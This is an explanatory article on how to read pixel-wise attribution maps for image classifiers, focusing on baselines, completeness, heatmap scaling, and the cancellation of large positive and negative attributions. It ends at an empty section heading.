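# Reading pixel-wise attribution maps: complex images and cancelling positive and negative contributions

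## What does a pixel-wise attribution map show?

A pixel-wise attribution map is an array of numbers, one for each pixel of an image. Each number represents how much its pixel raised or lowered a chosen output of a neural network, such as the network's score for "dog". People usually view the array as a heatmap, alone or laid over the image, and also call it a saliency map or a sensitivity map. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model, and researchers have shown them to eye doctors alongside a network's diagnosis of a retinal scan.

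These maps can be hard to read for two reasons. They get more confusing as the image contains more objects, texture and detail. Their positive and negative scores can also be large but nearly cancel, so that the output is only a small remainder. Both problems depend on what the scores mean and how they are processed for display.

### Images, logits and baselines

A network receives an image as an array of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. An image classifier turns these into one raw score per class, called a logit. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard photo collection with 1,000 categories, therefore produces 1,000 logits per image. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

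Anyone who makes a map first has to choose which output to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, uses the logit of one class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the probability instead. The two choices can produce different maps, because the probability of "dog" depends on every logit. A pixel that lowers the logit for "wolf" raises the probability of "dog", even if it doesn't change the logit for "dog".

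A pixel-wise attribution map shows how much each pixel contributes to the difference between a model's output for an image, such as the logit for "dog", and its output for a reference input called the baseline. Measuring a pixel's contribution requires a comparison with what the output would be without it, but a pixel cannot be absent from an array, so the baseline provides a replacement value. The baseline is often a completely black image, though some researchers use a blurred copy of the image, random noise or the average of the training images. A positive attribution means that the pixel raised the output relative to the baseline, and a negative one means that it lowered it.

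The choice of baseline matters quite a lot. With a black baseline, a black pixel equals its reference value, so integrated gradients (explained below) gives it a score of zero. This is why the black parts of a killer whale stay dark in one of the maps in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), even though they belong to the animal the network recognised.

A crude edge detector can measure the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels by subtracting one from the other, so that its weights are +1 and −1. If the pixels have the values 100 and 99, the output is 100 − 99 = 1. With a black baseline, where both pixels start at 0, the attributions are +100 and −99. With a grey baseline, where both start at 99, the attributions are +1 and 0. The output is 0 at either baseline, so both pairs of attributions add up to 1. The pairs differ because each attribution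 is measured from the pixel's baseline value.

### Computing the scores

In a linear model like this one, a pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. A deep network has many layers of weights with non-linear steps between them, so no single weight belongs to a pixel. Researchers have developed several other ways to calculate a pixel's contribution in these networks.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in a pixel's value. In the two-pixel model, the gradients are +1 and −1, whatever the pixels' values are. A positive gradient means that brightening the pixel slightly would raise the output. The gradient measures this sensitivity, not how much the pixel has contributed to the current output.

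Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, which gives +100 and −99. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) accept the reasoning behind this for linear models, where weight times value is a sensible measure of contribution. The method fails when the output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, although the input raised the output by 1.

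Real networks do this too. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes a photo to which Google's Inception network gave a probability of 0.999961 for "fireboat". The gradient-times-input scores added up to only 0.000046, so nearly all of the prediction was missing from the map. The map also highlighted pixels below a bridge, though those pixels had no obvious connection to the boat.

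Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a fix, collects gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the image. For pixel *i* the score is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *f* is the chosen output, *x* is the image, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). With a black baseline, the image gradually brightens from black to the full photograph as α increases. A program computes the pixel's gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel's value. In the levelling-off example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½. The input changes by 2, so the score is 1, the full rise in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 steps usually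 bring the sum within 5% of the correct total.

Occlusion sets one pixel to its baseline value, runs the network again and records how far the output falls, without using gradients. Blacking out the first pixel of the two-pixel model lowers the output from 1 to −99, so that pixel scores 100. Blacking out the second raises the output from 1 to 100, so that pixel scores −99.

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. For an image, the exact calculation switches the pixels from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in some order. It records how much the output changes at each pixel's turn, repeats this for every possible order, and averages each pixel's changes. In the two-pixel model, both orders give +100 and −99. Even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has too many possible orders, because it has 10,000 pixels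 and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for an exact calculation at around 20 features. Programs therefore sample some of the orders. Many of the partly switched images are unlike anything in the training data, which Sundararajan and colleagues suspected could distort the scores.

All these methods except the plain gradient agree on the two-pixel model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that gradient times input, integrated gradients with a black baseline and one-pixel occlusion all equal weight times value on any linear model.

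The methods stop agreeing once pixels interact. If a model multiplies two pixels that both have the value 1, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a black baseline give ½ to each. Occlusion gives 1 to each, since removing either pixel makes the output zero, so its scores add up to 2 for an output of 1. If the model instead returns the smaller of two pixel values, 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first pixel, while Shapley values again split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, which seems right, since both are calculated correctly under different rules for dividing credit.

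### Completeness

Integrated gradients and Shapley values share a property called completeness. All the attributions add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

where *aᵢ* is the attribution of pixel *i*. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, two methods that pass the output score backwards through the network, aim for a total of this kind as well. The plain gradient does not have the property, and occlusion has it only in special cases such as linear models.

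According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. With completeness, the scores are in the same units as the output, and the scores for a group of inputs can be added up. Sundararajan and colleagues added up scores in this way for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs contributed −3%.

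Completeness also ties the positive and negative scores together, because the output fixes their sum. In the two-pixel model the total must be 1, so if the first pixel has +100, the second must have −99. The same is true of a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels. If the logit for "dog" is 12 higher than for the baseline and the positive attributions add up to 500, the negative ones must add up to −488. Completeness doesn't limit the size of either total, as long as the two sum to 12.

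In the two-pixel case with a black baseline, any method that meets the usual requirements of completeness, sensitivity and linearity gives the same large scores, +100 and −99. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) contains a proof that such a method must match gradient times input exactly when the model is linear. Changing the baseline does change the scores, as the grey baseline showed.

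### From scores to a picture

Nobody reads 150,528 numbers, so a program turns them into colours. Each step throws something away.

The program first reduces the scores for the three colour channels to one score per pixel, and the result depends on the order of operations. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) takes the absolute value of each channel's score and then adds them, while *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds the scores first and then takes the absolute value of the sum. If a pixel's channels score +5, −4 and 0, the first method gives 9 and the second gives 1.

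Maps also differ in how they show the sign of each score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows the two usual forms, absolute values and different colours for positive and negative scores. A third option is to delete the negative scores, as in *LibraGrad* (2024). There is a decent argument for using absolute values in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that they made clearer pictures on ImageNet, possibly because a ball has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background. Still, absolute values discard useful information, according to *A matter of attitude* (2023), which proposes separate maps for positive and negative gradients. The argument from the ball example is also weaker for attributions with a baseline, where a negative score means that the pixel lowered the output. When Sundararajan and colleagues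 kept the signs for a retinal scan, with green for positive and red for negative, the insides of the lesions came out red and their edges green, a pattern that absolute values would have hidden.

The obvious way to then fit the scores to a screen's range is to give the largest score the full brightness of 255 and scale the rest in proportion. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* on the positive scores for a fireboat photo. Only about the 500 highest-scoring pixels were visible, and they held just 7.7% of the total. Across 63 images, it took around 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80% of the attribution.

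Most programs deal with this by clipping, which gives every score above some cut-off the same full brightness. The usual cut-off is the 99th percentile. Without clipping, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a map can show little more than one bright pixel. In the fireboat photo, Sundararajan and colleagues examined the pixels that together made up 75% of the attribution. Clipping raised the brightness of the faintest one from about 10, which looks black, to about 50. The drawback is that the top 1% of pixels all look alike. Some methods also clip the low end. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023), for example, sets the lowest 80% of scores to the same minimum.

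The effect of scaling is harder to see but matters more for reading the map. The program divides the scores by the largest one (or by a high percentile), so brightness shows a pixel's score relative to that value, not the size of the output. The table shows three two-pixel cases, each with a baseline output of zero.

| Attributions | Output | Brightness with absolute values | Brightness with signs kept |
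|---|---|---|---|
| +100 and −99 | 1 | 255 and 252 | 255 green, 252 red |
| +100 and +99 | 199 | 255 and 252 | 255 green, 252 green |
| +0.100 and −0.099 | 0.001 | 255 and 252 | 255 green, 252 red |

If the map shows absolute values, all three pictures are identical, although the outputs range from 0.001 to 199. Keeping the signs distinguishes the second picture from the other two, but the first and third still look the same. If the program scales positive and negative scores separately, as Sundararajan and colleagues describe, even +100 and −1 appear as equally bright green and red.

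For example, the fireboat post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog shows gradients for the photo at several levels of brightness, from nearly black to the original, each as its own picture. The post explains that all the pictures are easy to see only because each was normalised separately. On a common scale, the last few would have looked almost black, because the network's output had levelled off and the gradients were tiny.

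## What does it mean when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel?

Because completeness fixes the sum of a map's scores but not their sizes, two very different maps can have the same sum. Two totals tell such maps apart. The net total is the sum of all attributions with their signs, which completeness ties to the output. The gross total is the sum of the absolute values, so negative scores make it larger. The cancellation ratio compares the two:

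$$c = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i a_i\right|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

Here *aᵢ* is the attribution of pixel *i*. The ratio is 0 when all the attributions have the same sign and 1 when the positive and negative attributions cancel completely.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, defined this ratio for a single component of a language model, such as one neuron. They replaced the component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another, measured how the model's prediction changed, and repeated this for many pairs of prompts. A ratio of 1 meant that the increases and decreases cancelled out over all the pairs. Adapting the formula to a single image means summing over its pixels instead of over pairs of prompts.

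A map with the scores +1.2 and −0.2 has a net total of 1, a gross total of 1.4 and a cancellation ratio of 0.29. The edge detector's scores of +100 and −99 also have a net total of 1, but their gross total is 199 and their ratio is 0.995. The negative score cancels a sixth of the positive one in the first map and 99% of it in the second. Small differences in the ratio matter a lot near 1, because the gross total is 10 times the net total at a ratio of 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999.

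Scaling all the scores by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, so +0.100 and −0.099 also give 0.995. Switching to the grey baseline changes the edge detector's scores to +1 and 0, and the ratio drops from 0.995 to 0, even though the model, the image and the output are the same. Ratios from different images or models are therefore comparable only if the baseline and the attribution method are the same.

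The ratio also depends on how finely the map divides the image. Four pixels with scores +50, −49, +3 and −3 have a gross total of 105 and a ratio of 0.99. If the first two pixels form one region and the last two another, the scores in the regions sum to 1 and 0, and the ratio is 0. Merging pixels can lower the gross total but never raise it, so the ratio for regions is never higher than for pixels. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, found a related effect when attributing a language model's answer to the words of its prompt. Grouping words changed how much credit the prices and other product details received, partly because contributions of opposite sign cancelled within a group.

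### A small difference between large numbers

When the ratio is high, small errors in the scores can cause a large error in their sum. If the edge detector's scores of +100 and −99 are each off by 1%, they could come out as +99 and −99.99. Their sum would then be −0.99 instead of 1, a change of 1.99 that reverses its sign. Errors of 1% in scores of +1.2 and −0.2 would change their sum by at most 0.014.

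In general, if each score can be off by a fraction ε of its size, the net total can be off by ε times the gross total. As a share of the net total, the largest possible error is

$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{\sum_i |a_i|}{\left|\sum_i a_i\right|} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - c}$$

In numerical analysis, the gross total divided by the absolute net total is called the condition number of the sum. Relative errors in the terms can grow by up to this factor in the result. The condition number is 1.4 for +1.2 and −0.2, and 199 for +100 and −99. The net total can change sign once the relative error ε in the terms exceeds 1 − *c*, which is about 0.5% for the edge detector.

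| Attributions | Net total | Gross total | Cancellation ratio | Largest shift from 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 and −0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.29 | 0.014 |
| +100 and −99 | 1 | 199 | 0.995 | 1.99 |
| +0.100 and −0.099 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.995 | 0.00199 |
| +500 and −488 in all (the "dog" photo) | 12 | 988 | 0.988 | 9.88 |

These are worst cases, in which every error pushes the sum in the same direction. Independent errors partly average out. Suppose a map has 10,000 scores, of which 5,050 are +1 and 4,950 are −1, for a net total of 100. Errors of 1% in the worst direction would reduce the net total to zero, but independent random errors with a typical size of 1% would usually change it by only about 1. The worst case is more relevant when the errors have a common cause, such as a calculation with too few steps.

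Integrated gradients has an error of this kind because a program can take only a limited number of steps along the path. *IDGI* (2023) points out that two later variants of the method, which follow other paths, have the same error. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit for this error. With *k* equal steps, the limit is the average rate at which the gradient changes along the path, divided by 2*k*, so doubling the number of steps halves the limit. The paper's method spaces the steps unevenly to make the limit as small as possible.

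The usual check on this error is to add up the computed scores and compare the sum with the real difference in output. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between them equals the numerical error in the integral for the whole output. The gap does not measure the error in each pixel's score, because errors in different pixels can offset each other. If a program gave the edge detector's pixels +110 and −109, the map would pass the check perfectly even though both scores were about 10% too large in magnitude.

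A map can also fail the check when its individual scores are fairly accurate. A common target is to get within 5% of the correct total, which allows an error of 0.6 in the "dog" example. That is 0.06% of the gross total, so the sum of scores that are each accurate to within 1% could still miss the target by a wide margin.

The number of steps needed varies a lot between models and between layers of the same model. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) extends integrated gradients to models that score how similar two sentences are. In one model, attributing the score to the ninth layer took 50 steps to reach an average error of 0.005 (for scale, one example pair had a similarity score of 0.82). The seventh layer took 1,000 steps to reach an error of 0.002. For layers closer to the input, the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps. In another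 model with the same number of layers, 2,500 steps brought the error at the input down to about 0.01.

Rounding adds a further error, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Gao and Baidoo (2026), in *Dekker's floating point number system and compensated summation algorithms*, note that demand from AI has pushed hardware towards formats with fewer digits. They analyse ways of adding numbers that track each rounding error and correct for it. The most advanced are about as accurate as ordinary addition with twice as many digits, but none of these methods can correct a score that was already 1% off before the addition.

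The net total for a whole image need not be uncertain, even when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. It equals the difference between the network's outputs on the image and on the baseline, so two runs of the network give it without adding up any scores. The sum over a region can't be checked this way, because completeness applies only to the whole map. If a region contains scores of +100 and −99, the sign of its sum is only as reliable as those individual scores.

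### Do the largest scores explain the output?

When a map has both positive and negative scores, the largest scores can add up to far more than the output, or to a number with the opposite sign. The common assumption that the highest-scoring pixels account for most of the output can therefore fail, though it works when all the scores have the same sign.

Möller and colleagues sorted the attributions for each of 1,000 sentence pairs by absolute value and added them up from the largest down. The top 5% added up to 77% of the model's score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. For some pairs, the top attributions could add up to a negative number. To get the standard deviation below 5%, they had to include at least 78% of all the attributions. These attributions are for pairs of word features, but the same arithmetic applies to pixels.

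Cancellation can also make a ranking less informative. Yeh, Taly and colleagues studied this in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), which concerns training-data attribution. This method scores each training example by how much it helped or hurt a model's prediction on a new example. They found that scores of opposite sign often cancelled, which left most training examples with large scores. If nearly every example has a large score, the scores are poor at identifying the ones that matter.

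They measured cancellation by comparing how strongly the training examples pushed on a group of the network's weights with how far those weights moved during training. They also call the result a cancellation ratio, but it has no upper limit, so it is closer to a condition number. In a small text classifier, the ratio was 16,789 for the bias terms, which are constants the network adds regardless of the input, and 2,555 for the other weights. Almost every training example pushes on a bias term, often in opposite directions, so the term can barely move even when the individual pushes are large.

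Yeh and colleagues then tested the scores by deleting the training examples with the most positive or most negative influence and retraining the model. Deleting helpful examples should lower the prediction for the correct class, and deleting harmful ones should raise it. The average changes were −0.036 and +0.011 when the scores included the bias terms, and −0.065 and +0.046 when they didn't. Leaving out the bias terms therefore made the scores better at identifying influential examples, even though these terms made up only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings (the layer that turns words into numbers). The table shows the same test with scores computed from one layer at a time.

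| Layer used for the scores | Ratio (Yeh and colleagues' version) | Change after deleting helpful examples | Change after deleting harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |

The two layers with less cancellation gave much better scores. With the last layer, deleting the supposedly harmful examples made the predictions worse. The comparison between layers is weaker evidence than the test with the bias terms, since layers differ in many ways besides cancellation. The result applies to pixels only by analogy, because pixels and training examples play different roles. But a heatmap with large scores almost everywhere would have the same problem, as its brightest pixels would hardly stand out from the rest.

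### Strong evidence on both sides, or none at all

A net total near zero can mean that the network had almost no evidence about the class, or that it had strong evidence both for and against it. Suppose one map for "dog" has scores of +0.2 and −0.2, and another has +200 and −200. Both net totals are zero, but if the model is linear, setting the negative pixel to its baseline value raises the logit by 0.2 in the first case and by 200 in the second. The second output therefore depends on a balance that a small change to the image could upset.

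The cancellation ratio is 1 in both cases, so it can't separate them either. Only the gross total can, because it is 0.4 in one case and 400 in the other. A scaled heatmap doesn't show this difference, even if the colours keep the signs, because the program scales each map separately. To tell the cases apart, a reader needs the gross total or a colour scale with numbers, and a rough idea of how large this network's logits usually are.

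Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, studied this ambiguity in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One neuron in its first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed very little to the logit for "3". They split its contribution into 16,384 routes, one for each way of passing through the next two layers of 128 neurons each. The routes' positive and negative totals were similar in size to those in cases where the neuron had a large net effect, but here they nearly cancelled.

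Other neurons later in the same network also had small net effects. Some had strong routes that cancelled, while others had only weak routes, and the net score alone could not distinguish these cases. Liu and colleagues chose the first-layer neuron because it was often active but its activity was a poor guide to its contribution. It shows that such cancellation can happen, but not how often.

### When a single pixel's score cancels

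The gross total shows cancellation between pixels, but cancellation can also happen earlier, while a method is computing the score of one pixel. The pixel then gets a score near zero and looks irrelevant, even if changing it would change the output a lot. The gross total doesn't reveal this because it adds up the finished scores.

With integrated gradients, this can happen along the path from the baseline to the image. Take a model with one pixel *t*, a baseline of 0 and the output

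$$f(t) = 4t(1-t)$$

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0. The gradient is 4 − 8*t*, which is positive in the first half and equally negative in the second, so its average is zero and integrated gradients gives the pixel a score of 0 at *t* = 1. But the gradient there is −4, so darkening the pixel slightly would raise the output quite steeply. Any method that satisfies completeness must also give the pixel 0, because the output is the same at the image and the baseline and there is only one pixel.

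In this example, a program that evaluates the gradient at the start of each of *k* equal steps gets a score of 4/*k* instead of 0. The error is 0.2 with 20 steps and about 0.013 with 300. A score that should be zero can therefore look slightly positive just because the program took too few steps.

Shapley values can hide a pixel in a similar way, because they average its effect over different sets of pixels that are already switched on. Take two pixels that are each either 0 or 1, and the model

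$$f(a,b) = -1 + 2a + 2b - 4ab$$

The output is +1 if exactly one of the pixels *a* and *b* is on and −1 otherwise. Switching on *a* raises the output by 2 if *b* is off and lowers it by 2 if *b* is on. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders of switching the pixels on, so the Shapley values of both pixels are zero. The map is blank, although when both pixels are on, switching either one off would change the output from −1 to +1. Occlusion would give each pixel −2, but those scores add up to −4, while the difference in output between the image and the baseline is 0.

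Effects that change sign with the context also occur in real models. Mohammadi asked an open-weight language model to choose between a cheaper and a faster flight, and added the word "only" before the lower price. With the original wording, this raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Across 1,024 versions of the question, made by combining ten small changes to the presentation, the word raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. Averaging over all these versions would hide most of the word's effect in any one of them. To address this, Mohammadi proposes reporting each Shapley value alongside the effect of removing the word from the full prompt and the effect of adding it alone.

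An input's contributions through different routes in the network can also cancel. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that computes *a* + *b* − *ab* from two inputs. If *a* = −1 and *b* = 2, the output is 3. With a baseline of zero, *a* contributes −1 directly and +1 through the product *ab*, so integrated gradients gives *a* a score of zero, even though setting *a* to zero would lower the output from 3 to 2.

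When routes nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can also make an important component look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues found this with a fast gradient-based method for estimating how much each component of a language model matters. Suppose a component's direct effect is +100 and its effect through later layers is −99, so its true total effect is 1. If the method overestimates the size of the second effect by 1%, the estimated total is 100 − 99.99 = 0.01, a hundredth of the true value. They looked at three components that the method had badly underestimated. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total, a sign of strong cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

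Scores can also cancel within a single pixel of a colour image, because each pixel has three channels. For example, suppose a model subtracts the green value from the red value. A yellow pixel with red and green values of 200 gets +200 for red, −200 for green and 0 for blue. If the program adds the channels before drawing the map, the pixel gets a score of zero, just like a black one. The zero is correct in that replacing the whole pixel with black would not change the output, but a small change in the pixel's colour would change it.

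### The impossibility theorem

In the example with *f*(*t*) = 4*t*(1 − *t*), the score is zero but the output is sensitive to the pixel. If *f* were always zero, the output would not depend on the pixel, but the score would still be zero, so the score doesn't distinguish these two models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is very general.

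The theorem is about using a pixel's attribution to predict how the output would respond if the pixel's value changed within some range around its current value. It applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy both conditions.

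The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The pixel's value can vary continuously, and the baseline (or part of it, if it is a set of images) lies outside the range in question. A black baseline meets this condition unless the pixel is nearly black itself.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. Whatever the output does inside the range, the set must include models that behave this way there and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Networks with ReLU units, a standard building block that outputs zero for negative inputs, can do this if they are large enough.

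Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the image is compatible with any attribution. If a model responds to only one pixel, linearity and completeness force that pixel's score to equal the output at its current value minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the current output is 1 and rises as the pixel gets brighter. The score is +1 if the baseline output is 0, but −2 if the baseline output is 3. Changing the baseline output can therefore produce any score without changing the model's behaviour near the image.

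It follows that no rule based only on the score can reliably tell two kinds of nearby behaviour apart, such as whether the output rises or falls as a pixel gets brighter. The rule's chance of being right on the rising model it handles worst, plus its chance of being right on the falling model it handles worst, can't exceed 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves. So a positive attribution does not imply that brightening the pixel would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the pixel's brightness.

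Bilodeau and colleagues give an example of researchers drawing such conclusions. Ruishan Liu, Shemra Rizzo and others (2021) used Shapley values to study which patients cancer trials should admit. They took values close to zero to mean that an admission rule had no effect on the trial's overall result for patient survival. The theorem shows that this does not follow from the values alone.

The theorem does not show that the attributions are wrong. They still divide the difference in output between the image and the baseline as the method guarantees, but this is separate from how the output would change near the image. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and trained networks might be more regular than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this partly by proving an average-case result for a family of very simple curves, where the sign of a complete and linear attribution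 disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases.

Second, they ran experiments on real data. For each of eight datasets, including three image datasets, they trained ten networks and sampled 20 examples. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they tested whether the attributions could predict either the direction of the change or whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments.

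The plain gradient does better in theory, because it measures the slope at the image and ignores the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect sensitivity to a feature if the range of changes is small enough. On tabular data, the gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better than chance, but on images every method, including the gradient, was close to random guessing. The image test used only ten sampled pixels and changed them one at a time. People usually read a heatmap for larger areas, so the result is stronger evidence against reading single pixels than against reading whole regions.

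What they propose instead is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times on changed inputs. To find out whether an output depends on a pixel, for example, one can try random values for that pixel and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change faster than a known rate *L*, then *n* runs will detect a change of size ε within a range δ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

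and will never raise a false alarm. For *L* = 1, an output change of 1% and a pixel change of 5%, five runs give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary independently. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a watermark of ten pixels would take about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%, and by the same calculation twenty pixels would take about 200 million. Comparing the output with and without the whole watermark takes only two runs, but it would miss a case in which two halves of the watermark have large effects that cancel.

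## Why do networks give pixels large attributions of opposite sign?

Large attributions of opposite sign have at least five causes: evidence for and against a class, filters that compute differences, correlated inputs, evidence that several classes share, and gradients that fluctuate from pixel to pixel. These causes can produce similar heatmaps that need different interpretations. A red patch on a cat may mean that the cat lowered the logit for "dog", while a red pixel next to a green one in a clear sky may only mean that the network compares neighbouring pixels. Several causes can affect the same map, so telling them apart usually takes a further experiment.

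### Evidence for and against a class

If a photo shows a dog and a cat, the dog can raise the logit for "dog" while the cat lowers it. Training encourages this, because the standard loss for classifiers pushes the "dog" logit down on every photo labelled "cat". Suppose the dog's pixels all have positive scores, totalling +9, and the cat's all have negative scores, totalling −7. The net total is then 2, the gross total is 16 and the cancellation ratio is 0.875.

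*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) shows a map of this kind, with positive scores on a dog and negative ones on a cat. The method splits gradient times input into a positive part, a negative part and a remainder that should have no effect on the output. It looks for the split that makes the positive part as high and the negative part as low as possible while keeping the remainder near zero. The clean division between the animals is therefore partly a product of the method, which may also make the positive and negative totals larger than a standard method would.

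A direct test is to replace the cat with a plausible background and run the network again. If the cat was evidence against "dog", the logit should rise by about 7, or exactly 7 if the model is linear and the new background matches the baseline. The scale of the pattern also helps identify such evidence, which gives most of an object the same sign, so summing the scores over the whole object does not cancel it out.

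Even a region sum with a clear sign may not reflect evidence in the image. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) studied a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen on CT scans. They estimated Shapley values for blocks of tissue, replacing removed blocks with the value of air. For a score that measured spurious detections, blocks within a single organ sometimes had opposite signs. Some parts of the organ may have encouraged the false detections while others discouraged them. The signs could also come from the replacement itself, since an organ with a block of air in it is an unusual image, and the researchers acknowledge that such replacements can create artifacts. They tested only eight scans and call the trends preliminary.

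### Filters that compute differences

The edge detector, which subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, is a filter of this kind. If the two pixels are 100 and 99 and both have a baseline of *b*, their attributions are 100 − *b* and −(99 − *b*). These add up to 1 for any *b*, but how much they cancel depends on *b*.

| Baseline value | First pixel | Second pixel | Gross total | Cancellation ratio |
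|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | −99 | 199 | 0.995 |
| 90 | +10 | −9 | 19 | 0.947 |
| 99.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 | −50 | +51 | 101 | 0.990 |

With a baseline of 99.5, both pixels have small positive scores, because one is slightly brighter than the baseline and the other slightly darker. With a baseline of 150, both scores have the opposite sign from the ones they have with a black baseline. The network and the photo are the same in every row, so the negative score in the first row doesn't show that the second pixel was evidence against anything.

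The same happens with any filter whose weights add up to zero. If *m* is the average brightness of the patch under the filter, a pixel's score with a black baseline splits into two terms:

$$w_i x_i = w_i m + w_i (x_i - m)$$

The terms *wᵢm* add up to zero over the patch because the weights do, but their absolute values add up to *m* times the sum of the absolute weights. The output comes entirely from the terms *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *m*). For the edge detector, the scores of +100 and −99 split into +99.5 and −99.5, which cancel, and +0.5 and +0.5, which make up the output. Bright areas therefore get larger cancelling scores than dark areas with the same contrast. For example, pixels of 200 and 199 score +200 and −199, while pixels of 10 and 9 score +10 and −9.

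Early layers of image networks contain many filters like this. Each pixel falls under several overlapping filters, so part of the effect cancels within the pixel and doesn't appear in the map. The rest remains wherever later layers weight neighbouring filter positions differently.

No single grey baseline removes the cancellation across a whole photo. With a baseline of 99.5, a darker pair of pixels with values of 50 and 49 gets −49.5 and +50.5. A blurred copy of the photo works better as a baseline because it roughly matches the local brightness everywhere. However, the scores then measure only what the fine detail adds to the output for the blurred copy. If the network already recognises the dog in the blurred copy, the map does not show what that recognition is based on.

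Changing the baseline also tests for this cause. If the gross total falls sharply with a blurred baseline while the net total stays about the same, difference filters probably produced most of the cancellation. A cat that counts against "dog" should still have a negative region sum, unless the network can recognise the cat in the blurred copy.

### Inputs that occur together

Suppose a network plays a video game and estimates its chance of completing each level. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level, and the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall. It could also add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add 101 and subtract 99. As long as the coin and the wall always appear together, all three versions of the network make the same predictions, so they fit the training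 data equally well.

Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If the contributions were the weights, the penalty would be 2 for the first network, 10 for the second and 20,002 for the third, so extreme splits would be unlikely. In a deep network, a coin's contribution depends on many weights in several layers, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that a moderate split like +3 and −1 is unlikely.

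The negative score for the wall correctly describes the second network, because a wall without a coin would lower its estimate by 1 point. The score does not mean that walls make the level harder, or that the network learned this from the data. Showing the network a wall on its own reveals which split it uses. To test whether the split is arbitrary, one can train several networks from different random starting weights. An arbitrary split should vary between them, whereas real evidence against a class should recur. Neighbouring pixels in photos are also strongly correlated, so a network has similar freedom in dividing weight among them.

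### Pixels that remove noise

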